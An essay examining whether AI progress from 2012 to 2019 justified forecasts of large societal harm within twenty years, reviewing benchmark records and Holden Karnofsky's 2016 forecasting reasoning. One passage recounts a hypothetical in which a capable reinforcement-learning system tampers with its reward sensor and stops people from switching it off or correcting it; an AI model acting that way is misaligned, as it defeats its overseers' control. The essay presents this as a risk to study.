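# Did AI progress in the 2010s justify expecting large societal problems within twenty years?

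## What was expected, and what would make it justified

Between about 2012 and 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) programs became much better at identifying what a photograph shows and at turning speech into text, and later in the decade they began to produce images, voices and passages of writing. Some people concluded from this that AI might cause large problems for society within twenty years. Others, including well-known researchers in the field, thought that the conclusion did not follow from the progress.

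It is hard to judge whether the worried group had good grounds, because "AI will cause large problems" combines several predictions, and the twenty years are not yet over for any forecast made in the 2010s.

### Neural networks, deep learning and the year 2012

*They used physics to find patterns in information* (Davour, 2024), an explanation of that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, compares most software to a recipe. A programmer writes the steps and the computer follows them. Machine learning replaces the steps with examples. To build a program that tells cats from dogs, engineers show it many labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels.

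The procedure often adjusts an artificial neural network, which consists of nodes, each holding a number, and connections between them, each with a strength. A picture sets the values of the first layer of nodes, each later layer computes its values from the layer before, and the last layer gives the answer. The network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, called weights or parameters. A method called backpropagation starts from the gap between the network's answer and the right one and works backwards from the last layer to the first, changing each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the gap. Deep learning means training many-layered networks this way on large amounts of data.

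*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum, recounts how Frank Rosenblatt presented a simple neural network to the public in 1958, how AI researchers had largely rejected the approach by the early 1970s, and how cognitive scientists revived it in the 1980s. Even then, neural networks could not consistently beat other methods because they lacked data and computing power. ImageNet, a vast collection of labelled photographs from the web that Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford completed in 2009, provided the data. The computing power came from graphics chips (GPUs), which manufacturers had designed for drawing 3D scenes.

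In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto combined these pieces in a network now known as AlexNet, which Krizhevsky trained on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. They entered it in the annual ImageNet contest, where a program gets five guesses at the right label for each photograph, out of 1,000 possible labels. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (reprinted 2017), reports that AlexNet missed with all five guesses on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. By Hsu's account, almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards. The 2012 starting date is still something of a convention, because a Swiss group's network had won four image contests in 2011, but those used smaller datasets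 and the wins did not change the field.

How the Toronto group won matters more to the argument about society than the size of the win. Most vision researchers had believed that a vision system needed careful design by people who understood the task. Around the time of AlexNet, reviewers for the field's leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, they thought, gave no insight into how to design such a system. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew the opposite lesson, that a general learning procedure with enough data and computation beats hand-programming on complicated tasks. They also expected their results to improve simply with faster chips and bigger datasets. If that holds for photographs, it may hold for many other tasks, which people could then automate without a new theory of each one. But photographs may be an unusually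 favourable case, and much of the later disagreement depends on which of these possibilities a person believed.

### Three claims in one

The expectation of large problems within twenty years rests on three claims:

1. AI was improving fast.
2. The improvement would continue, and would spread from recognising things to other abilities, such as reasoning, planning and scientific work.
3. AI would hurt society badly before society had adapted to it.

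Each can fail separately. The speed might be partly an illusion. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and scores can rise because people tune their systems to the test.

Progress could also be fast but never spread beyond a limited set of abilities. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that many of the people he spoke with seemed to assume that machines would need separate inventions to match each human ability. Reading the scientific literature, choosing an important question and designing an experiment might each require a fundamentally different algorithm. On that view, machines would become excellent at recognising faces and speech but stay poor at research for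 decades. Karnofsky thought recent results gave some support to the opposing view, that a few general methods work across a very wide range of tasks, but he considered the question open.

Even if the progress does continue and spread, society may still cope. Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole, but he was worried partly about surprise. In a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that rapid and unexpected improvement would leave people less able to anticipate the risks, prepare for them and adapt. Harm also doesn't strictly require much spread. Better recognition of images and sound could by itself transform government surveillance. Karnofsky listed this among the important developments that might come without any more general breakthrough.

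In an invented example of how the claims combine, a person in 2016 is 90% sure that the progress is real, gives a 40% chance that it continues and spreads if it is real, and gives a 30% chance of serious harm if it does both. The chance of the whole chain is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 11%. A sceptic who agrees on everything else but gives only a 5% chance that the progress continues and spreads would put the whole chain at a little over 1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of eight, even though they accept the same benchmark scores and the same account of what powerful AI would do to society.

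### Names for advanced AI

Forecasts from the period seldom predict "large problems" directly. More often they give a date for some level of AI, and the levels differ:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is, in the definition that Karnofsky took from Wikipedia in 2016, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can.
- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is a term from surveys of experts. In the version Karnofsky used it means AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Other surveys word it differently, so a result means little without its wording.
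- **Transformative AI** is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Karnofsky added a more detailed test, under which AI would count as transformative if it met any one of three conditions. The first is that AI systems can do, unaided, all the work that human scientists would need to do to develop a technology that drives such a transition. The second is that they can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers. The third is that a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself. A system that excelled at research but did everything else badly might therefore count as transformative without being AGI.

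Readers kept underestimating how much change the term "transformative AI" implied. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and pointed out that the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. He also wrote that the full effect could arrive late, as long as developments in AI had more or less locked it in, much as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. This makes later scoring harder, because it is not obvious how an observer would recognise a locked-in revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of the term and describes all of them as somewhat ambiguous.

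None of these levels is harmful by definition. Forecasting transformative AI means forecasting upheaval, but that upheaval might turn out very well, so a disaster caused by it must be less likely than the upheaval itself. But AI well short of transformative can also do damage.

### Which problems, and how large

People who expected trouble mainly had three kinds in mind. The first was loss of work. If machines can drive, staff a warehouse and handle routine office tasks, many people may lose their jobs or see their pay fall. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. Karnofsky thought this harm was less extreme than the other two and relatively likely to build up gradually, leaving chances to respond.

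Another was misuse, where people use AI to do harm on purpose. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed threats to digital security (such as automated hacking), physical security (such as drone attacks) and politics (such as surveillance and fabricated recordings). Karnofsky was concerned about a later stage, when AI speeds up the development of some enormously powerful technology and an authoritarian government or a terrorist group gets hold of it. He called the potential damage "nearly limitless".

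The last was upheaval or loss of control from systems far more capable than those of the day. Karnofsky classed this as a type of accident. Engineers train some systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. One such system learned to play Atari games with the score as its reward. In his example, a much more capable system working outside a video game might find that it can get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and preventing anyone from switching it off or changing it back. This would meet the goal its designers specified but not the one they intended. Testing might not reveal the behaviour, because it depends on abilities and opportunities that the system gains only later. Karnofsky did not think such a catastrophe likely overall, since he expected people to take precautions, but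 he had found that opinions on the question differed widely.

"Large" needs a fixed meaning, or everyone can claim to have been right whatever happens. The industrial revolution is too high a bar, since it would leave out both world wars. A fatal crash of a self-driving car, or a single fraud with a cloned voice, is too low. A reasonable bar lies at the scale of a national crisis. From here on, a problem counts as large if AI is a main cause of it and if, in at least one big country, it does one of the following:

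- raises unemployment by about five percentage points, or cuts pay to a comparable extent, for a year or more (roughly what the United States went through after the financial crisis of 2008);
- kills thousands of people, or costs about 1% of a year's national output;
- breaks an institution on which the whole country depends, such as an election, the power supply or the payment system.

These figures are round, and someone could defend a threshold twice as high or half as high. Small harms count if they add up to the same total. An incident that somebody stopped before it did much damage does not count, though it may be good evidence about whether a large problem is coming. A problem can meet the threshold and still be far smaller than the global catastrophe some forecasters had in mind, so it would not prove them right.

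### Justified, and borne out

Whether the expectation was justified depends on what people could know when they formed it, not on whether later events bore it out. A doctor who orders a scan for a symptom that means cancer one time in ten has made no mistake if the scan comes back clear. Similarly, results that appeared in 2016 should not affect whether we judge a forecaster or a sceptic to have been reasonable in 2013.

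If a forecast correctly gives an event a 10% chance, the event still fails to occur nine times out of ten, so its absence cannot refute the forecast and is only weak evidence against it. Suppose a sceptic gave the same event a 1% chance. The sceptic then put 99% on the event not occurring and the forecaster put 90% on it, so its absence would shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1, while its occurrence would shift them towards the forecaster by a factor of ten. A run of forecasts is more informative, but it has to be quite long. Of twenty independent events that each have a 10% chance, two should occur on average, but there is still a 12% chance that none does.

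A 10% chance can also be enough to act on. Suppose the harm would cost 100 units, and spending 1 unit on preparation would reduce it by a fifth. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 units, twice the amount spent. Karnofsky argued for spending on AI risk in this way, because he judged that the stakes more than made up for the low probability.

But the same calculation fails if the real chance was one in a thousand, because the expected saving is then 0.02 units. It also fails if nobody could do anything useful that early, a possibility Karnofsky took seriously. He declined to argue that a big enough disaster outweighs any probability, however tiny, though on paper it does. He wrote that being unable to prove that a probability is very low is not enough to show that it is reasonably high. So even when the stakes are high, a forecast needs evidence for its probability.

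Karnofsky chose twenty years more for planning reasons than because of any property of AI. Philanthropy often produces results slowly, by helping a research field grow, so a problem twenty years away is urgent for a funder. He thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away.

Twenty-year forecasts made between 2012 and 2019 end between 2032 and 2039. By December 2026, the earliest have run for 14 years and the latest for 7. Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast, which gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within twenty years, is halfway through.

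Ten quiet years out of twenty would not necessarily halve the risk, though. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the twenty years, about 5% would remain after the first ten. But Karnofsky, for one, wrote in 2016 that the risks he described did not apply to the AI systems of that time, and anyone who agrees will expect most of the danger late in the period. If only a fifth of the risk fell in the first ten years, about 8% would remain after ten quiet years. The claims about speed and spread can be checked sooner, because evidence on both has accumulated every year since 2012, starting with the test scores themselves.

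## How fast machines learned to recognise and generate images, speech and text

The record of progress is clearer for recognition than for generation, because recognition tests have right answers. The longest consistent series of results comes from the ImageNet contest, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017 with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. From 2012 the organisers left the data unchanged, and they kept the answers to the test photographs secret.

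### Photographs

The contest's main score is the top-5 error, the share of test photographs on which all five of a program's guesses miss the official label. Programs get five guesses because each photograph has only one official label but may show several objects. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple, a program that names the apple first hasn't really made a mistake. At first the organisers also scored programs on their first guess alone, and on how far off their wrong answers were. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, found that all three scores ranked the entries in the same order.

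Their paper gives the winning scores up to 2014. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) gives the 2015 score, and *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) gives the last two. The table covers entries trained only on the contest's own photographs.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error | Errors removed since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
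| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 25% |

A trained human who took the same test had an error rate of 5.1%, so machines passed people on this test in 2015. Karnofsky singled out 2012, when the error fell by 9.4 percentage points, compared with a typical yearly fall of about 3. But the error fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015. A reader in 2015 could see four years of improvement, beginning with AlexNet. The first two year-to-year changes are slightly less reliable than the later ones, because the organisers replaced 321 of the categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012.

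AlexNet's 16.4% error rate is higher than the usually quoted 15.3%. Krizhevsky and colleagues reached the lower figure by adding two networks that they had first trained on all of ImageNet, some 15 million images. Both figures come from averaging the predictions of several networks, and a single network had an error rate of 18.2%.

The 2010 and 2011 winners had relied on features that people designed, such as summaries of the directions of edges in each patch of a picture, and trained only a fairly simple classifier on top of them. AlexNet learned its features from the raw pixels. Its first five layers were convolutional, which means that each one slides a set of small filters across the whole picture, so that a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner detects it everywhere. This needs far fewer weights than connecting every pixel to every node, but the network still had 60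 million of them. Three further choices made it possible to train something that large:

- Each node outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a test on a smaller network, this simple rule reached a given level of accuracy six times faster than the usual S-shaped curve.
- The team split the network across two graphics chips, because it did not fit into the memory of one. Training took five to six days.
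- To stop the network from memorising its examples, the team trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, and switched off a random half of the nodes in two of its layers at each step. A node could then not depend on particular partners.

Depth mattered too. When the team removed any one of AlexNet's middle layers, first-guess accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Later winners had many more layers, and He and colleagues trained networks with up to 152, compared with AlexNet's eight.

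After 2015 the yearly gains shrank to less than one percentage point, partly because the test left little room for improvement. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that 0.3% of the official labels were wrong, and about a quarter of GoogLeNet's errors came from pictures that showed many objects with little indication of which one the label named. ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced that year's competition would be the last.

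Scores on harder visual tasks started lower and remained below 100%. In the contest's detection task, a program must find every object from 200 categories and draw a box around each one. Programs score higher for finding more of the objects and lower for false alarms, and a perfect program scores 100%. Park, Liu and colleagues report in the organisers' summary, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (2017), that the best score rose from 23% in 2013 to 73% in 2017. More data explains only part of the rise. Russakovsky and colleagues compared one Amsterdam team's entries and found that the larger training set of 2014 added 3.7 points to the score of the team's old method, and a year of improvements to the method added another 5.8.

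### Speech

Speech researchers measure a program's accuracy by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Their standard test in this period was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls between strangers on a given topic. A companion set, CallHome, has calls between friends and relatives, who talk more casually.

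Karnofsky's 2016 summary shows the error rate on Switchboard falling steeply, from about 24% in 2011 with the older statistical method to about 16% that same year with deep networks and about 8% by 2015. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) is the source of the last figure (8.0%). It also reports earlier error rates of 43% for a good system in 1995, 19.3% for Cambridge University in 2000 and 15.2% for IBM in a 2004 evaluation. The 24% was therefore not the best result available in 2011. It came from comparing the old and new methods in otherwise similar systems, which fairly shows what deep learning contributed but is a misleading starting point for a trend. In Karnofsky's figures, errors fell by two-thirds in four years, whereas among the best systems they fell by about half in eleven (this is rough, because the evaluations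 used different recordings). The early benefit of deep learning was partly that it made good results easy to get. By 2015, several groups could reach 12–14% with much simpler systems than IBM's of 2004.

Saon and colleagues used a 1997 estimate to put human error on Switchboard at about 4%, and expected machines to match it "within the next decade". Seventeen months later, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft claimed to have matched human performance. Its system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. The difference on Switchboard was roughly 20 words in a test of 21,400.

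The human figures came from Microsoft's weekly transcription work, in which one person types and a second listens and corrects. The company wanted to measure professionals' error rate in their ordinary work. Its paper also cites earlier measurements on a similar test, where people's error rates were 4.1% to 4.5% when they worked with extreme care and 9.6% when they worked quickly. "Human level" could therefore mean anything from about 4% to 10%, and whether a machine had reached it depended on which transcribers it was compared with.

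IBM ran its own human transcription tests and got lower error rates, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concludes that parity was attainable on Switchboard but not yet achieved, and was "a distant dream" on CallHome. IBM attributed the difference to the training data, nearly all of which resembled Switchboard, and to the general tendency of speech systems to perform badly on speech unlike their training data. Microsoft's follow-up, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), accepts that there is no fixed human error rate. It finds that people and machines mostly made mistakes on the same words. The notable exception was that the machine tended to confuse "uh", which speakers use to keep their turn, with "uh-huh", which listeners use to tell the speaker to go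 on. In August 2017 Microsoft reported that its system had reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, equal to IBM's human figure.

### Faces

A program that recognises a face has one right answer to find. A program that invents a face has none, and in 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a way to train one anyway, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The method sets two networks against each other:

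1. The generator takes a list of random numbers and turns it into a picture. At first the picture is noise.
2. The discriminator looks at a mixture of real photographs and the generator's pictures, and gives each one a probability of being real. Backpropagation adjusts its weights so that real photographs get higher probabilities and generated ones get lower.
3. The discriminator's weights then stay fixed while the generator's change. Because the discriminator is itself a network, backpropagation can run backwards through it and work out how each pixel would have to change for the picture to seem more real. The generator's weights move in that direction.
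4. The two steps alternate, many thousands of times.

In symbols, D(x) is the probability that the discriminator gives to picture x being real, and G(z) is the picture that the generator makes from random numbers z. The discriminator's training raises, and the generator's training lowers, the quantity

average of log D(x) over real photographs + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated pictures.

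If the generated pictures matched the real ones in every statistical respect, the best possible discriminator would output ½ for every picture, and the quantity would be 2 × log ½, or about −1.39. In practice training can go wrong, for example when the generator produces only a few kinds of picture that fool the discriminator. The generator's training score also doesn't measure picture quality, because it depends on a discriminator that keeps changing, so a generator can improve while its score gets worse.

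The faces generated in 2014 were small, grey and blurred, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that their samples were better than those from existing methods. Late in 2015, Alec Radford and colleagues produced recognisable colour faces of 64 by 64 pixels. In 2017, Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia reached 1,024 by 1,024, or 256 times as many pixels, by training on small pictures first and adding layers for finer detail. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* introduced their next system, StyleGAN, in December 2018. StyleGAN feeds adjustments into every layer, so that the coarse layers control pose and face shape and the fine ones control features such as hair and skin colour. Many of its faces pass for photographs at a glance.

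Researchers usually score such pictures by the Fréchet inception distance. They run real and generated pictures through a network trained to recognise ImageNet categories, then compare the averages and spread of its internal values for the two sets. On a collection of 70,000 portraits, StyleGAN scored 4.4 and the team's previous design scored 8.0, where lower is better. The score is useful for comparing two generators on the same photographs, but it doesn't measure whether people would be fooled, and a generator that copied its training photographs would do very well on it. Sharon Zhou and colleagues tested people's judgement in *HYPE* (2019). With unlimited time to look, participants misjudged about 28% of a mixture of real portraits and StyleGAN's best-looking ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so people were often fooled but could still tell real from generated better than chance. StyleGAN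 also learned only one subject at a time, and its makers had cropped and aligned the portraits it learned from.

### Voices and text

Most synthetic speech before 2016 either joined recorded fragments or computed the sound from a simplified model of the voice. In *WaveNet* (2016), Aäron van den Oord and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained a network to produce the sound wave directly, at 16,000 points per second, predicting each point from those before it. Listeners rated the naturalness of sentences from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced them. In American English, WaveNet scored 4.21, the best older system 3.86 and real recordings 4.55, so WaveNet closed about half of the gap between the older system and real recordings. At the end of 2017, another Google system, Tacotron 2, scored 4.53 against 4.58 for a professional speaker. The ratings are for short sentences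 read aloud in a neutral manner, in the voice the system trained on, so they provide little evidence about how natural the systems would sound in a conversation or an argument.

Progress on text came last. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next word (or piece of a word) across about eight million web pages. To write, it picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports how it did on tasks for which it had received no specific training. On passages whose last word a reader can guess only from the wider context, it guessed that word correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for earlier language models. It could also answer questions, translate and summarise, but poorly. It correctly answered about 4% of a set of real search-engine questions, and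 its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random.

GPT-2 impressed readers by keeping to a subject and a style for several paragraphs, but nobody had a good way to measure this ability. OpenAI's best-known example, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, was the best of ten attempts. When the company released the full model in November, it cited a survey in which people rated the credibility of the model's text 6.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for a version with less than a quarter of the weights. These ratings measured how believable the text seemed, which can be high even when the text is false.

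### Atari and Go

The most cited evidence of progress outside perception came from games, which test whether a program can act. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported on the Atari-playing program mentioned earlier. It used the same network design and settings for 49 games, learned each game from the screen and the score, and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of moves before scoring any points.

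DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, won eight of ten games against a professional in October 2015 and four of five against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether these wins should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware went into the program. A 2017 successor learned without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times at no risk, which few jobs allow.

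### What the scores hid

The first warning about image recognition came in December 2013, when the run of ImageNet records had barely begun. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every picture they tried, usually with changes too small to see, and AlexNet labelled a whole row of the altered pictures "ostrich". A network trained on handwritten digits was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but it was wrong every time after a far weaker change designed for that network. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks trained on different examples.

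These pictures show that a network reaches its answers quite differently from a person, and that it can have a low average error yet still fail in ways that anyone who looks can find. They don't show how often it fails in ordinary use, because an attacker has to look for such pictures.

Another suspicion was that after years of work on one test, researchers had fitted their programs to it. To check this, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing programs' first-guess accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. If fitting to the old test had caused the drop, the newest programs should have lost the most, but the ranking barely changed, and programs that did better on the old photographs improved slightly more on the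 new ones. The progress was therefore real, but the programs were sensitive to slightly harder pictures. The drop disappeared when the team used only the photographs that human checkers had found clearest. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that a statistical bias in how the team had matched the new set to the old one made it harder than intended, and that correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

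Scores fell further on *ObjectNet* (2019), a set of deliberately unusual photographs. Andrei Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, with instructions on how to turn the object, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. They collected 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which overlapped with ImageNet's categories. On those 113, leading programs scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. A person can recognise a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, but web photographs seldom show one, and the programs had evidently learned a good deal about where and how people photograph chairs. The drop overstates how much worse the programs would have done on a user's everyday photographs. It is a better guide to how they would have done in a household robot, which sees objects from many angles.

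The human error rate was also a weak benchmark. The 5.1% figure comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the first paper to claim a better result, reported an error of 4.94%, well within that margin. A second person, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of 258 images wrong.

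The first person and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of errors. Of the person's errors, 37% were confusions between similar categories, such as some of the 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not knowing or remembering that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet rarely had trouble with breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and 13% of the pictures it got wrong had a colour filter on them. Small or thin objects caused none of the person's errors, and only one of the pictures the person got wrong had a filter. The team behind the 2015 claim warned that doing better on this test, which rewards a memory for dog breeds, did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

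### What a careful reader could infer in 2019

By 2019 there was strong evidence that AI was improving fast, at least on fixed tests of recognition. The ImageNet gains were large and continued for years under many different teams. Recht and colleagues found that the gains carried over to photographs that nobody had tuned a program to, which is evidence that they were not just an artefact of the benchmark.

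The evidence that machines had robust abilities was much weaker. The results for CallHome and ObjectNet made plain that scores described as "better than humans" fell well short of showing that a machine could take over a job that depends on seeing or listening. It is less clear how much this should have counted against a twenty-year forecast, because a weakness in 2019 need not last until 2039, and no data series yet showed how quickly such weaknesses were shrinking.

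Generated images, speech and text improved noticeably, but the rate of improvement was hard to measure. Researchers used one score for faces, another for voices and several for text, and the human ratings came from different people answering different questions. Similar methods had worked on photographs, speech, games and text within seven years, which was some evidence that progress would spread further. However, nearly all of these systems still needed separate training for each task, and GPT-2, the main exception, did most of its extra tasks badly.

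## The case that upheaval within twenty years was a real possibility

Karnofsky made the most careful public case for this view in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and well before StyleGAN or GPT-2. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He called this estimate moderately robust, meaning he was fairly, though not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would still yield 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would yield 1% or more.

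### Surveys and trend lines

He started with surveys of AI researchers but gave them little weight. In the survey he trusted most, the median year by which leading researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving was 2024, and the mean was 2034. But he believed the respondents had answered without thinking carefully. Their dates might be too early because they were unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late because they had overlooked how fast money and people were entering the field.

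The main trend forecasters had studied was the falling price of computing power, which they used to estimate when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. Karnofsky thought this might already have happened. If so, machines lacked something other than computing power, and forecasters could not use the trend to predict when machines would match human abilities.

He still used surveys and trends as a check. He would have thought about the question quite differently if the surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if sufficient hardware had clearly been several decades away.

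### A few general methods

The argument depends mainly on the possibility that a few general methods could do most intellectual work. Karnofsky distinguished intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that perform them. People have a vast number of intellectual functions, but the brain may perform them by reusing a small set of algorithms with minor changes. He thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with both this idea and its opposite, and that most earlier progress in AI had come from specialised methods.

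Recent results moved him towards the few-algorithms view, mainly because they covered so many tasks. Deep learning had set records in recognising photographs and speech, and researchers were also using it to describe pictures in sentences, translate phrases, answer questions and play dozens of Atari games. He admitted that the newer uses had seldom reached human level. He concluded that more work on deep learning, plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar generality, might enable machines to outperform people in enough fields to be transformative.

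The evidence for this step was suggestive but quite thin. The successes were mostly on tasks with plenty of examples to learn from or a score to improve, and much scientific work has neither. Karnofsky himself noted that researchers had found it difficult to combine deep learning with symbolic and logical reasoning.

### The list of core open problems

To find out how much was missing, Karnofsky relied on three early-career researchers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They drafted a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that seem important and that people can do but nobody had reproduced in a machine. They also discussed research that might solve each one. Open Philanthropy then held a meeting with three more young researchers, and all six kept revising the document.

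Karnofsky wrote that the list of problems was not clearly long, although the group might well have missed many. Several might share a solution or be solved by improved deep learning. None clearly required a large number of breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or new discoveries about the brain. Unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, was one possible serious obstacle. He thought it could slow progress dramatically, but saw no reason to be confident that it would. By contrast, he could name several hard steps in growing meat from stem cells, some of which involved slow experiments and regulatory approval. Together, the group's personal estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more within twenty years.

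Failing to find an obstacle is good evidence only if the searchers would probably have found one that existed. In an invented example, a person starts with a 5% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. If it really is that close, a search for obstacles finds nothing 90% of the time. If it is further away, everything depends on the skill of the searchers:

- Good searchers find nothing only 10% of the time, so an empty search raises the 5% to 32%.
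- Mediocre searchers find nothing half the time, so an empty search raises it to 9%.
- Poor searchers find nothing 90% of the time, so an empty search leaves it at 5%.

Nobody knew which kind of searchers the six were, but Karnofsky gave a reason to trust them more than laypeople. He had assumed that creativity would be especially hard to reproduce, and learned from them that it stops being a major challenge once a system has a good model of the problem and a way to judge solutions. This suggests that they understood the methods of 2016 well. But foreseeing what will block a technology over twenty years is a different skill, and no one had a track record in it.

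### Past false alarms and the burden of proof

Some people told Karnofsky to discount such forecasts heavily because AI researchers had been wrong before. He agreed that researchers had overestimated progress in at least one earlier period, and thought there was a substantial chance he would have believed them at the time. But he found that they had been fairly cautious since the 1970s, so he discounted their optimism only partly.

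He also accepted that such an extreme claim needs a strong argument, but not an overwhelming one. The agricultural and industrial revolutions both happened within the past 10,000 years, and the industrial one within the past 300. Each sped up innovation, which arguably made another such change more likely.

### How much of this rests on the pace of progress

Karnofsky's argument depends less on the pace of AI progress than one might expect. Fast progress supports the idea that a few methods serve many tasks, but the number of tasks those methods reached matters most for that idea. If the ImageNet error had fallen half as fast while deep learning still spread to translation and games, his argument would have been nearly as strong. The list of open problems rests on judgements about what was missing, and the reply about extreme claims rests on economic history, so neither depends much on pace.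 The pace matters more indirectly, because impressive results attract money and researchers, which speed up later progress. Karnofsky thought that AI stood out from other technologies because it combined striking recent progress, a plausible account of how that progress might continue, and no obstacle that anyone could clearly name.

A later calculation shows how far a forecaster can get without looking at AI's achievements at all. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 from how long people had been trying, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), compares this to predicting tomorrow's sunrise with no astronomy, only a count of past sunrises. The simplest formula of this kind is Laplace's rule of succession. After n years of failure, it puts the chance of success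 within the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1).

AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2021 it had gone 65 years without success (n). Over the next 15 years (m), the rule gives a 15/81 chance of success, or about 19%. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance in the first year, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious goal, so any sensible version must start lower. Davidson's best guess was 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

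The youth of the field and the growing effort could bring a forecaster close to 10% before considering any benchmark results. Karnofsky's forecast therefore depends less on the disputed meaning of those results, and the results added less than many worried readers probably believed. A sceptic could reasonably start near the bottom of Davidson's range and would then need strong evidence from AI research itself to reach 10%.

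### Friends, private conversations and vague concepts

Karnofsky's three main advisers were also close friends, whom he knew through his earlier charity work and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He said they were not a representative sample of researchers, and added in his companion essay that he might be in an "echo chamber".

To test this, his team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside its circle, deliberately including likely critics, and had held 25 conversations by the time he wrote. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior people in private laboratories. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive. But this is a weak check, because most of them had not spent much time on the question, several prominent people whom the team suspected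 of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and it is easier to support a plan to study risks than to endorse a probability.

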